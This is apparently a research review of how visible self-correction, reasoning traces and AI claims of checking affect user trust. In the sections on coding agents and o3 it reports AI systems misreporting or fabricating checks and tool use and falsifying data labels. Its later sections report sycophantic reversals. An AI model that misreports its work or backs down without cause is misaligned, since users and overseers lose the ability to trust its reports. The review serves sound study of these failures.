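
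### How readers used their impression of the trace

After each judgement, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. Trace readers said yes 56.5% of the time, the lowest share of any group. Readers of the one-sided argument, which a different model had written after the fact, said yes most often, at 83%.

Trace readers accepted 87% of the answers whose traces they found helpful and 36% of the others. The paper's figures imply that about 55% of the answers with traces rated helpful were right, compared with about 44% of the others, so acceptance differed far more than accuracy did. A helpful rating was a real but very weak sign of a right answer, with a diagnosticity of about 1.2. However, readers rated helpfulness after giving their verdict, so some may have called a trace helpful because they had already accepted its answer.

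The trace seemed to help most on problems that participants said they couldn't solve. They judged 58.9% of those answers correctly with a trace, 56.7% with the two-sided arguments and 46.7% with the answer alone. Trace readers also had the lowest false trust on these problems. The order reversed on problems whose answer participants claimed to know at once, where people who saw only the answer were right 80% of the time and trace readers 63.6%. These subgroups are even smaller, so the reversal could easily be due to chance. It could also be real, if long, plausible traces sometimes lead people to abandon correct answers.

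### More trust, same scores

Fernandes and colleagues had 559 people solve problems with an AI rather than grade its answers. Participants answered ten logical reasoning questions like those used for US law school admission, with a chatbot open beside each question. They had to send it at least one message per question and could then answer as they liked. The chatbot was right on five of the ten, so anyone who always copied it would score five.

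| | Answer alone | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Participants' estimate of their score | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Overestimate | 1.74 | 1.96 | 2.44 |
| Trust in the AI (out of 5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |

The comparison between the summary and the answer alone is cleaner because GPT-5 powered both. Summaries raised trust by about a fifth of a point, a small but statistically clear difference, and did not change scores. This comparison is also the closest to what most users of commercial products see.

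The summaries may have changed what people accepted even though the score didn't change. With five right answers and five wrong ones, a summary that made people accept one more of each would leave the average score about the same. The paper doesn't report how often people followed right and wrong answers separately, so we can't tell from it whether summaries persuade people equally of both.

The full-trace group did clearly worse than the other two, but it differed from them in more than the trace. It used a smaller open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b, because GPT-5's full reasoning isn't available. The researchers chose questions on which the two models scored the same, but the models' wrong answers may not have been equally convincing. This group also had to press a button to see the final answer after reading the trace. Fernandes and colleagues argue that the button should have encouraged people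 to think for themselves, so the harm from the trace may be larger than it looks. That is plausible, but people could also skip the button and answer without seeing the AI's conclusion.

People in all three groups overestimated their scores, thinking they had got about eight questions right. The full-trace group's overestimate was larger because its members scored lower but gave about the same estimate. Participants who said they carefully plan, monitor and evaluate their thinking when working with AI overestimated their scores slightly more than the rest.

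Participants also rated their confidence in each of their answers. If the reasoning helped them spot doubtful answers, the gap in confidence between their right and wrong answers should have been wider. The gap was 6.5 points out of 100 with the answer alone, 6.2 with a summary and 4.7 with a full trace, and the variation between groups was no larger than chance would produce. After reading the reasoning, people rated their confidence in the AI's answer at 77 or 78 out of 100, although it was right only half the time.

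Their comments suggest this was because many of them made little use of the reasoning when deciding. About 35% of the full-trace group described accepting the chatbot's answers with little evaluation, compared with 27.5% of the summary group. Only 21% of the full-trace group and 29% of the summary group described working out an answer first and then comparing it with the AI's reasoning. Another tenth of the full-trace group found the traces a burden, and one participant called them "so incredibly long".

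### Trust from a display with no reasoning in it

A display of thinking can raise trust even when it contains no reasoning. In *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026), 234 people asked a chatbot for advice, once about a habit they wanted to improve and once about a situation that had upset them. For two of the three groups, a panel labelled as the chatbot's thinking appeared for five seconds before the advice. It contained only a promise, either of expert guidance based on evidence or of empathy without judgement.

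GPT-4o generated the statement and the advice separately, using the same advice prompt in every group. The promise of expertise still raised ratings of understanding and trust from 61.7 to 71.6 on a 100-point scale. The promise of empathy raised ratings of warmth from 4.0 to 4.7 out of 7 but had no clear effect on understanding and trust. Neither promise clearly changed how competent the chatbot seemed.

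Only one of the four items on the trust scale was directly about trust. The pause may have mattered as much as the words, because the third group had neither the panel nor the five-second wait. One participant said the display let them "trust that it was taking its time to answer me seriously". But the chatbot was not using the time this way, since the thinking panel had no influence on the advice.

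This experiment had no right or wrong answers, so it can't show whether anyone trusted bad advice. But the extra trust was unrelated to the quality of the advice, which makes it a clear case of what Jacovi and colleagues call unwarranted trust. A displayed "let me double-check" might raise trust in the same way if readers respond to the impression of effort.

### Which mistakes readers notice

To benefit from reading a trace, people need to notice errors in it. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people a picture, a short scenario and an AI's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, with step-by-step reasoning. Some of the reasoning had no errors. In the rest, the researchers had removed a necessary step, added a contradiction or inserted an invented detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error and then rated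 their trust in the system.

| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error | Trust (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Step missing | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

People can spot some errors, and they lower their trust when they do. Participants who caught an error rated their trust at 1.99 on average, while those who missed one rated it at 3.12, almost the same as people who read reasoning without errors. The researchers asked everyone whether there was an error, so ordinary users, who get no such reminder, would probably miss more.

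Missing steps were the hardest fault to notice. They were also the most common fault in unedited reasoning, appearing in roughly 56% to 68% of the explanations from six models. A displayed check can likewise look complete while leaving out the step that needed checking. A reader of the coat trace, for example, would have to notice that its check didn't cover the discount.

Park and colleagues also varied the wording of the explanations, using hedges such as "might" in some and confident words such as "definitely" in others. Participants reported errors in 50.4% of the hedged explanations, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones, while their trust hardly changed. These averages are low enough that they seem to include explanations without errors, so part of the drop may be fewer false alarms. If hedging does make people read more critically, a "hmm" or a "wait" might do the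 same, and self-correction could then help readers find errors even if it was uninformative in itself.

The task limits how far these results apply. People disagree about moral questions, and participants mostly trusted the system when they agreed with its verdict (correlation of 0.82). Someone reading a proof has no such opinion to rely on. They might examine the steps more carefully, or give up and defer to the AI.

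### When the explanation contradicts itself

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, used factual questions, which do have right answers. Each of their 308 participants answered eight hard ones, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, after seeing a response from a fictional AI called Theta. Half of its answers were wrong. Some came with an explanation, some with links to sources, some with both and some with neither:

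| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The wrong answers were more popular at first because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Palod and colleagues describe this pattern for reasoning traces, and the figures here fit it. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, although people clicked on a link only about a quarter of the time when they could.

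Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. In one of them, Theta answered "yes" to the question about Brazil and then gave the country's population as about 213 million, out of about 430 million for the continent. People still agreed with 69.7% of these answers, compared with 83.3% of the wrong answers whose explanations were consistent. The contradictions evidently made some readers doubt the answers.

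Kim and colleagues didn't control where the contradictions appeared, so the difference may partly reflect those three questions. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so anyone in the experiment who rejected an answer because of one was right. But a reasoning trace can contradict itself and still reach the right answer, as the coat trace does when it puts the discount at 35 and then at 30. A reader who had learned from Theta to reject any answer whose explanation contained two conflicting figures would wrongly reject the coat answer.

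An AI that writes "Wait, that's wrong" might prevent this by telling the reader which figure to ignore, but neither Park and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues tested a contradiction that the AI itself pointed out.

The layout of the reasoning also affects whether people find errors. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) had 50 people compare six ways of presenting GPT-5's reasoning, some with a planted error. Participants preferred layouts that set out a plan or divided the problem into parts, but they were better at finding errors in plain step-by-step text. The layouts they preferred led to more false alarms about correct reasoning, and to high trust with little willingness to check. Highlighting parts of the text can help people recognise right answers but also make wrong ones more persuasive, according to the literature review in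 *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought, a collaborative workspace for sensemaking, visualization, steering, validation, and trust* (2026).

### Separating self-correction from the rest of the trace

The traces in the exam experiment contained self-correction. In the integral problem, R1 stated a rule for simplifying the calculation and then wrote, "But wait: Is that property always valid? Let's check." It then proved that the rule holds, a check that could have exposed a mistake. Near the end, after settling on option A, the model wrote "But wait" again, but this time it just noted that the options have letters. The summary of the same trace mentioned neither passage.

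Trace readers accepted 75% of right answers and summary readers 66%, but the checks in the trace may not be the reason. The trace was also several times as long as the summary and showed every line of the working, and any of these differences could have raised acceptance. Participants also may not have read the checks. The researchers expected the whole study to take about 20 minutes, or two and a half minutes per problem at most, and this trace runs to several hundred words of dense algebra. Some participants may have been responding to how long and careful the solution looked.

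Features of a trace may also have opposite effects on trust. Length can suggest effort and raise trust, while backtracking could lower it by making the text harder to follow and revealing mistakes. If self-correction reduced acceptance by five points and the rest of the trace raised it by five, an experiment that compared answers with and without traces would find no effect. So a finding that traces raise trust doesn't show whether self-correction raises it, lowers it or has no effect.

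The experiments with voice assistants and typos varied whether the system corrected itself, but not in reasoning traces. Sen and Lee varied only who made the correction. Lim and colleagues' survey of reasoning methods includes several self-correction methods, in which a model criticises and then revises its answer, but none of these was among the six layouts in their experiment. As of late 2026, no published experiment seems to have edited only the self-correction in a trace and then measured which answers people accept.

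Such an experiment would need more than one comparison, because there are two ways to remove a correction. In the coat trace, a researcher could delete the words "Wait, that's wrong" but leave both figures, so the model appears to replace 35 with 30 without comment. Comparing this version with the original would show the effect of announcing the correction. The researcher could also have the model write 30 the first time. Comparing that version with the original would show whether readers think better or worse of a model that fixed a mistake than of one that made none. The answer is $132 in all three versions, and the researcher could add neutral text to the shorter ones to match their length, so any difference in acceptance would come from the edit.

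The researcher would also have to make the same edits to traces that end in wrong answers. Otherwise the experiment could show that self-correction makes people more likely to accept an answer, but not whether it helps them tell right answers from wrong ones.

In most of the models that researchers have tested, self-correction is more common in wrong answers, so it makes sense for a user to become warier on seeing "wait". An experiment with equal amounts of self-correction in right and wrong answers would remove the pattern that makes this wariness useful. It could measure how people react to self-correction, but not whether their reaction helps them judge the model's answers. Testing that would require unedited traces, which keep self-correction as frequent in right and wrong answers as it is in the model's actual output.

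Suppose self-correction widened the gap between people's acceptance of right and wrong answers by ten percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, the experiment would need roughly 750 judgements of right answers and 750 of wrong ones for each version of the trace, even if all the judgements were independent. Palod and colleagues had about 100 of each.

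## What does it mean when an AI says it has checked, or backs down when challenged?

A claim such as "I ran the tests" is only as reliable as the log that supports it. In a 2026 sample of reports by coding agents, more than a third contained at least one claim that the log contradicted or didn't support. Backing down after a user objects is also weak evidence that a model has found a mistake, because the objection alone can make the model drop a correct answer. Some recent models rework the problem when challenged and mostly fix real errors, while others back down without showing any work.

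### Comparing a claim with the log

An agent that works through a command line leaves a log of the commands it ran, their output and the files it changed. Suppose an agent repairs a shop's price calculator and reports, "I ran the tests and they all pass." A reviewer can search the log for the test command and read its output. The reviewer should also check whether the agent changed the code after running the tests. If it then edited the line that adds sales tax, the tests passed on an earlier version of the code. And if none of the tests covers discounts, a pass doesn't show that discounts work.

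A chatbot without tools leaves no such log. When it writes "I double-checked this", the only record of any check is its reasoning trace, which the leading commercial developers withhold. Even a check that appears in the trace may not have affected the answer. Claims about using tools are easier to test, since a model can't have used a tool it didn't have.

In April 2025 the research group Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run Python code, although it had no tool for running code in those tests. When users questioned these claims, the model often defended them by making up more details. In one conversation it claimed to have run the code on a laptop.

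### How coding agents misreport their checks

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from real sessions on public software projects. One researcher labeled the claims in each report by comparing them with the preceding conversation and log, and another verified the labels. A claim counted as unfaithful if the log contradicted it or did not fully support it. At least one such claim appeared in 162 reports (37%). That figure covers all claims about the work, including miscounted files and wrong explanations, so the rate for claims about checks alone must be lower.

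To see what kinds of claim go wrong, the researchers studied a separate set of 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after users challenged them. Only 21 (6%) misreported the result of a check. Another 56 (17%) treated a real edit or a limited check as proof that something worked. In one case, an agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the program it was meant to run in. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent reported that the plugin should start normally. The plugin hung as soon as the user tried it. Another agent ran a tool that looks for faults in code but kept only the line "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." It reported "All clean", and a later run found a formatting error.

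Overstatements like these are harder to spot than an invented test, because a reviewer who searches the log will find a real check. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a comparison of four coding agents, describes a similar case. An agent reported in its closing message that its one test passed, but the code failed all three hidden tests it had to satisfy.

Agents seem to invent test runs less often. In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, Parikh (2026) ran 14 combinations of model and coding tool 18 times each and compared the final messages with the command logs. One count combined three faults: claiming that tests passed without running any, running a destructive command without mentioning it, and editing files but reporting almost nothing. Google's Gemini CLI had one of these faults in five of its 18 runs and Anthropic's Claude Code in two, while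 most of the others had none. However, 18 runs could easily miss a fault that occurs once in 20.

### Rates in system cards

Developers publish their own measurements in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of whether a model's final message on a coding task misrepresents what it did, including false reports of verification. At the highest reasoning setting, the older GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In another test, the search tool was broken, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention this ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra.

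Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 gives a 4.6% rate of dishonest summaries of coding work, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6, according to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026).

These figures are better evidence of improvement than of how often users will encounter a false claim. OpenAI deliberately chose tasks likely to produce misleading reports and left out the standard instructions its products use to discourage such reports. Yang and colleagues' sample from real sessions is closer to ordinary use, but it pools whatever agents the developers were running.

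### Asking the agent instead

Most users will find it easier to ask an agent whether its claim is true than to read its log, but the agent may repeat a false claim. When Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested GPT-6 Astra on a simulated research task, the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. When asked follow-up questions, it sometimes repeated the falsehood or withheld the correction.

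An agent may also admit a fault that nobody can confirm. Yang and colleagues began with 395 claims that agents had admitted were wrong or unsupported, but set aside 56 because they couldn't tell from the records what had happened. Some of those admissions may have been correct, while in others the agent may have been giving in to the user.

Another model can do part of the comparison if it has the log. When the researchers gave GPT-6 Astra each report and log and asked it to find any unfaithful claims, it found 60% of those that people had identified, and 79% of its flags were correct. With more detailed instructions based on the researchers' categories, it found 87%, and 91% of its flags were correct.

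### Why a new answer proves little

When a user objects and the model apologises and gives a new answer, the objection itself may have caused the change, whether or not the first answer was wrong. The new answer is therefore weak evidence that the model has found a mistake, even though it looks that way. Models tend to agree with users at the expense of accuracy, which researchers call sycophancy. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) reports that Sharma and colleagues (2023) traced such changes of answer to training that rewards agreeable replies over correct ones.

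The basic test is to challenge a model's right and wrong answers in the same words and compare how often it changes each. If it changes both at the same rate, users can't tell from its apology whether the first answer was wrong.

Early results often covered only changes from right to wrong. According to *No Matter Who You Are* (2026), the test that Sharma and colleagues introduced measures how often a model reverses a correct answer after the user writes "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". Laban and colleagues (2023) found that a bare "Are you sure?" changed 46% of answers, averaged over ten models and seven tasks, and lowered accuracy. By contrast, SycEval, a 2025 benchmark of maths and medical questions, counted changes in both directions. *PARROT* (2025) reports that models in SycEval gave way in about 58% of cases, and that changes from wrong to right were more common than the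 reverse.

### A worked example

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 80 right, and a user challenges every answer. The model changes 60% of its wrong answers and 40% of its right ones:

| | Right at first | Wrong at first | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer kept | 48 | 8 | 56 |
| Answer changed | 32 | 12 | 44 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The model is more likely to change its wrong answers than its right ones, so it has some ability to tell them apart. But it started with four times as many right answers as wrong ones. Even if all 12 wrong answers it changed become right, only 60 answers are right at the end, so the challenge lowers accuracy from 80% to at most 60%.

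The user sees the AI change 44 answers, 32 of which (73%) were right at first. Someone who kept every first answer would still have 80 right.

Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gives the general rule. If *a* is the initial accuracy, *c* the share of wrong answers that become right, and *k* the share of right answers that become wrong, then

change in accuracy = (1 − a)c − ak

A challenge helps only if *a* is below c / (c + k). In the example that threshold is 60% at best, so challenging the model would help if it started with 50% of its answers right but not if it started with 80%.

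The example assumes that users object to every answer, but in practice they probably object more often to wrong ones. Suppose they object to 30% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones. They would then challenge six wrong answers and four right ones. If the model changed its answers at the same rates as before, the share of right answers among those ten could rise from 40% to 60%. The same model now becomes more accurate when challenged, mostly because users picked out the doubtful answers.

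### Room to think again

Lee used the rule to test four open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. After each answer, the user's message was "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The model could then write a reply of limited length before giving its final answer. These are some of the results:

| Model, questions and reply limit | Right at first | Right answers lost | Wrong answers fixed | Change in accuracy |
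|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, exam subjects, 96 tokens | 65.8% | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 points |
| Qwen3-4B, exam subjects, 1,024 tokens | 66.0% | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 points |
| Qwen3-8B, exam subjects, 96 tokens | 70.2% | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 points |
| Qwen3-8B, exam subjects, 1,024 tokens | 70.5% | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 points |
| OLMo-2-7B, school science, 1,024 tokens | 76.6% | 12.8% | 36.8% | −1.2 points |

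With longer replies, the Qwen models fixed far more wrong answers, while the number of right answers they lost rose or fell only slightly. The loss for OLMo-2 is too small to distinguish from chance, but it fits the rule because the model's initial accuracy was just above its threshold of 74.2%.

Lee concludes that tests of sycophancy should let models reply at length. That seems right, but, as with the earlier experiments on telling a model to reconsider, the gains don't show that the challenge itself helped. The models had to give their first answers without any reasoning, so the long reply was also their first chance to work through the question.

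A model can apologize when challenged and still keep its answer. On the exam questions, OLMo-2 opened about 80% of its long replies with a concession such as "You're right" or "I apologize", but gave up only 20% of its right answers. In the larger Qwen models, no reply conceded and then kept a right answer. An apology from a model like OLMo-2 may therefore reflect its style of reply more than any error it found in its answer.

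*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) found much less correction after an empty challenge. The open-weight models it tested gave brief replies to short factual questions. Telling the models they were wrong unsettled right answers but rarely fixed wrong ones. Of 81 wrong answers that Qwen2.5-7B had repeated when asked again, further requests fixed two and starting a new chat fixed none.

The difference from Lee's results makes sense. A model can redo a calculation or compare the options in a multiple-choice question, but more reasoning won't supply a fact it lacks.

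However, when the user's message contained the right answer, the model corrected 75% to 95% of those 81 errors, depending on the wording. When the user suggested a plausible wrong answer, the model also changed many of its right answers to wrong ones. So if a user proposes an answer and the model apologises and adopts it, the user has learned little beyond what they already believed.

### Recent commercial models

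In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) tested eleven commercial models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. They replayed each conversation with and without the user's objection and asked for a final answer both times. The difference between the two answers shows the effect of the objection itself, which deals with the problem in Lee's design.

Six of the models also worked on arithmetic problems that involved tracking two counters through many rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly used the challenge to correct itself. When the user mildly disputed its answer without proposing another, it gave up wrong answers 65 percentage points more often than right ones. Only 15% of its replies showed any calculation when the user didn't object. Under four of the six polite objections, 70% to 91% did, and about 85% to 94% of the replies that showed calculation ended on the right answer.

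Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, gave up right answers 16.5 percentage points more often than wrong ones when the user stated the opposite answer fairly confidently. Of its replies with no visible calculation, 98% changed the answer. In one conversation, it had worked through 54 rounds and reached the right answer. After the user objected, it said it would recalculate, showed no calculation, and gave a new, wrong value. A user who took that announcement as a sign of care would have replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

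Most of the models ran with their reasoning off or at a minimum, so they may do better with it on. Models can also fail to correct errors in visible work. In a further experiment, Sonnet 4.6 received a written calculation with one round altered so that it led to a wrong answer. Under two kinds of dispute, the model corrected it only 57% and 38% of the time. It abandoned a correct calculation 6% and 4% of the time, so in this experiment a change of answer was a strong sign that the original had been wrong.

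Whether a model backs down also depends on how the user objects. On moral questions, where the researchers treated neither answer as correct, the models that changed their answers most after a user stated an opposing opinion were not the ones that changed most after a user merely disputed the answer. GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 points more often after an opposing opinion, but only 5 points more often after a mild dispute. For Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 3 and 15. A single sycophancy score would hide this difference. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that, in another set of tests, more aggressive challenges produced more agreement.

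Newer models seem to back down less often. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) reports less sycophancy in larger models and in those trained for reasoning. Parikh tested 38 models in scenes where, for example, a user insisted that 5 × 9 = 54 and became contemptuous. The oldest third gave way 43% of the time, compared with 23% for models released since mid-2025. But these scenes measure resistance to pressure, so a model could score well by never changing its answer.

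Progress is also uneven in coding. Parikh had a user insist on something that the project's own documentation contradicted. OpenAI's Codex went along without mentioning the contradiction in all six of its replies, and Claude Code did so in none of its six. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in three of six replies in Google's own coding tool and in all six in another tool, so the software around a model can change how it responds.

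### How people question answers in practice

How much this matters depends on how often users object. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied 489,283 pairs of AI answers and user replies from two collections of real conversations, recorded up to October 2025. About 369,000 of the replies followed an answer that made a checkable claim or recommendation. A language model sorted these replies into three groups: checking (asking for evidence or confirmation, as in "Are you sure?"), challenging (disputing the answer or proposing a different one), and accepting (carrying on without doing either).

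Users checked or challenged the AI in 28.7% of their replies, but the rate varied widely between conversations. Among conversations with at least five user replies, the most sceptical tenth had checks or challenges in more than 70% of those replies. These highly sceptical conversations were more common when people asked for technical help (14.0%) or information (12.4%) than when they asked for help with writing (5.2%).

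The figure could overstate how sceptical ordinary users are, because people chose to share the conversations in one collection publicly and agreed to have those in the other recorded. It could also understate their scepticism, because someone who looked up the answer elsewhere and then carried on would count as accepting it.

A user who wanted to verify a claim would often have had to search for the source or ask the same model again. About 32% of the answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address. Even after allowing for errors in detecting these appeals, Biswas and Lin estimate that they were ten to twenty times as common as web addresses.

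Users were slightly more likely to check an answer when it expressed uncertainty. Relative to accepting the answer, checking was 10% more likely and challenging 4% more likely. When people had asked for technical help, uncertainty was linked to more checking but less challenging, so some users may treat an AI's doubts as a reason to ask a question before they dispute the answer.

The study didn't record whether the AI's answers were right, so it can't show whether users object mainly to the wrong ones. Without that information, nobody can tell whether the objections people actually make raise or lower a model's accuracy.

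## What would make visible self-correction more informative to users?

The most promising change is to show users something they can check, such as a source or a test result, rather than wording that only sounds careful. A change works if it leads users to accept more of a model's right answers and fewer of its wrong ones. Links to sources had this effect in one fairly large experiment. Clearer layouts have mostly made reasoning more pleasant to read, and no published experiment seems to have tested telling users how often a model's corrections succeed.

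### Clearer layouts

In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) had Llama 3.3-70B write its solutions to primary-school maths problems as self-contained steps, each with its own goal, assumptions and result. Readers could click on a step to see which earlier ones it depended on. A second group saw ordinary step-by-step reasoning. The 80 participants each judged four answers, two right and two wrong, and the best-performing quarter earned a bonus. When a participant reported a mistake, the model tried again using their feedback.

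| Measure | Self-contained steps | Ordinary reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use (out of 7) | 6.09 | 5.69 |
| Usefulness (out of 7) | 5.83 | 5.43 |
| Trust (out of 7) | 6.13 | 6.03 |
| Answers judged correctly | 62% | 68% |
| Wrong answers put right after feedback | 36% | 60% |

Only the differences in ease of use and usefulness are statistically clear. The last row covers only people who spotted at least one mistake, which was 13 of the 37 who saw the new format and 24 of the 43 who saw the old one. Based on those counts and the accuracy figures, people who saw the new format accepted 65% to 76% of the wrong answers, compared with 44% to 64% for those who saw the old one. This difference could be due to chance, but it is the opposite of what the new format was meant to achieve. The new solutions were also about three times as long, which Schröppel suggests may have cancelled out their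 benefits.

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) got better results by rearranging the reasoning without adding to it. They gave 125 students ten solutions each, as plain text or in one of three interactive layouts. Students judged 85.6% of solutions correctly with a diagram of linked steps, compared with 73.5% with plain text. But nine of every ten solutions were wrong, so a student who rejected everything would have scored 90%, more than any group did. The diagram also helped students find the faulty step (85.2% against 66.1%), which they couldn't have done just by rejecting every solution. The experiment is therefore good evidence that layout can help people find planted errors, but it shows very little about whether they would accept right answers.

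Highlighting parts of a model's reasoning can make users more likely to accept wrong answers. *HoT* (2025) describes a method in which a model highlights facts from the question wherever they appear in its reasoning. In a test with 63 students, highlights raised acceptance of right answers from 79% to 84% and of wrong answers from 28% to 45%. Students decided about 15 seconds faster with highlights, so they may have checked less.

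The paper argues that highlights still help in practice because models are usually right. By its figures, highlights increase the share of correct verdicts only if the model is right more than about 75% of the time. But above about 78%, accepting every answer unread would increase that share more. Highlights are therefore the best choice only between about 75% and 78%, at least if accepting a wrong answer is no worse than rejecting a right one.

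### Showing how much of a trace is checking

*ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that displays the structure of a reasoning trace. Gemini 2.5 Pro divides a DeepSeek-R1 trace into phases and labels the passages within them with terms such as "Pausing to Rethink" and "Try Alternative". Eighteen people each examined three traces, one as plain text and two in different visual layouts.

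Participants who read plain text typically misjudged the share of the trace spent on verification by 14.6 percentage points. With either visual layout, the typical error was 0.3 points, as expected, since the tool displayed the share. The amount of checking surprised some participants. R1 had spent 88% of its steps checking and refining its answer to a question about the number of years between two events. One participant noticed that the model had solved all three problems before it began to check.

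It isn't clear whether this knowledge helps anyone judge an answer, because the questions were so easy that at least 16 of the 18 participants judged the answer correctly in every format. Some participants reported more doubt after seeing repeated self-checks and hesitations. Most of the others linked trust to understanding, and one said that confidence "comes from understanding how it got this result". But a clear argument can still be wrong, so understanding a trace is a weak basis for trusting the answer.

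The labels can also mislead. In the paper's example, R1 works out that a girl needs $5 more to buy a wallet, then recalculates and gets $5 again. The tool labels the recalculation "Correction" although nothing changed, so a user who counted corrections would credit the model with a repair it never made. A more useful label would show the answer before and after each check. Researchers already extract those answers from open traces to measure how often checks change them, so a developer could show users a line such as "six checks, answer unchanged".

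### Evidence in place of careful wording

For the coat problem, a note might replace "Wait, that's wrong" and "Let me check" with this:

> Changed: the discount, from $35 to $30, because 20% of 150 is 30. Rechecked: the tax. Not rechecked: the discount.

A coding agent might write, "12 tests passed after the last edit. None of them covers discounts." Users would then know what the check covered without having to work it out themselves.

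Where a log exists, software should use it to fill in these notes, because coding agents sometimes misreport their own checks. The stated reason for a change is the least reliable part of each note, since a plausible reason may have had no effect on the answer.

Nobody seems to have tested notes like these on users, but Kim and colleagues tested links to sources in their experiment with the fictional AI Theta. Adding links to a bare answer raised agreement with right answers and lowered agreement with wrong ones. The rise alone could be chance, but the difference between the two effects is statistically clear. Links also made people spend 30 seconds longer on wrong answers but only about 11 seconds longer on right ones. Forty-five participants wrote that they had overruled Theta when a source contradicted it.

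An older experiment, in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), also supports showing users evidence rather than explanations. People checking factual claims did best when ChatGPT's explanation was correct, judging 87% of claims correctly, but did worse than chance when it was wrong. Retrieved passages misled people much less on those claims.

The sources in Theta's answers were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Some participants said that links made an answer more credible just by being there, and Biswas and Lin cite research in which citations raised trust even when they gave the claim little support. A report that tests passed could raise trust in the same way for someone who never opens the log.

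Detailed evidence can also change people's attitudes without changing what they do. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that splits an AI's answer into separate claims, matches each to evidence in a set of papers, and flags unsupported claims. The tool also lists relevant claims the answer left out. Twenty-six researchers and engineers at NASA edited two AI-written texts about Mars exploration, one with this tool and one with ordinary citations.

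Participants trusted the AI less with the tool, rating their trust at 3.68 out of 7 compared with 4.22 without it. The researchers measured reliance by how much of the AI's text survived editing, with 1 meaning no changes. Reliance was 0.75 with the tool and 0.73 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants also found the tool harder to use. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that learning it left people less time to edit. They add that the tool's openness may have reassured some users about the system as a whole, and that it may have raised trust in some people while lowering it in others.

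The reliance measure counts every changed word equally, whether the edit removed an error or introduced one. If the tool led people to fix false claims and leave true ones alone, the score might not change. So the experiment shows that lower trust didn't lead to heavier editing, but it can't show whether people kept the accurate parts of the text.

### Publishing correction rates

Developers could publish how often a model's corrections repair or spoil its answers, alongside the rates of misreported work that some system cards already include. The choice of rate matters. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and changes its answer on 50 of them. Thirty go from wrong to right, ten from right to wrong, and ten from one wrong answer to another. The developer could truthfully report that corrections repair three answers for every one they spoil. But only 30 of the 50 changed answers (60%) are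 right. If 90% of the other 950 are right, users still have more reason to double-check a changed answer than an unchanged one.

The three-to-one figure would help someone deciding whether to use the model's self-correction at all. A user looking at a particular answer needs to know how accurate the model's answers are when they include a correction and when they don't. Developers should give both accuracy figures for each kind of task, because the benefit of checking varies so much between tasks.

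This proposal is untested. Jones and colleagues cite experiments in which people relied more on systems described as more accurate, so users might also respond to correction rates. But a single accuracy figure for a system is easier to use than two figures, one for answers with a particular display and one for answers without it.

### Can users learn from experience?

Users wouldn't need published rates if they could learn which displays of self-correction to discount, and many believe they do learn this. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a study of 192 people in the German-speaking world, participants said their trust changed with experience and that they had learned what to verify.

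The experiments that Jones and colleagues published in November 2026 suggest that this learning depends on finding out the right answers. Participants discussed four questions with an AI adviser that was always right, right half the time or always wrong. The adviser then argued against their answer to a fifth question, one they had felt unsure about:

| Adviser's record on the first four questions | Persuaded, with feedback after each question | Persuaded, without feedback |
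|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

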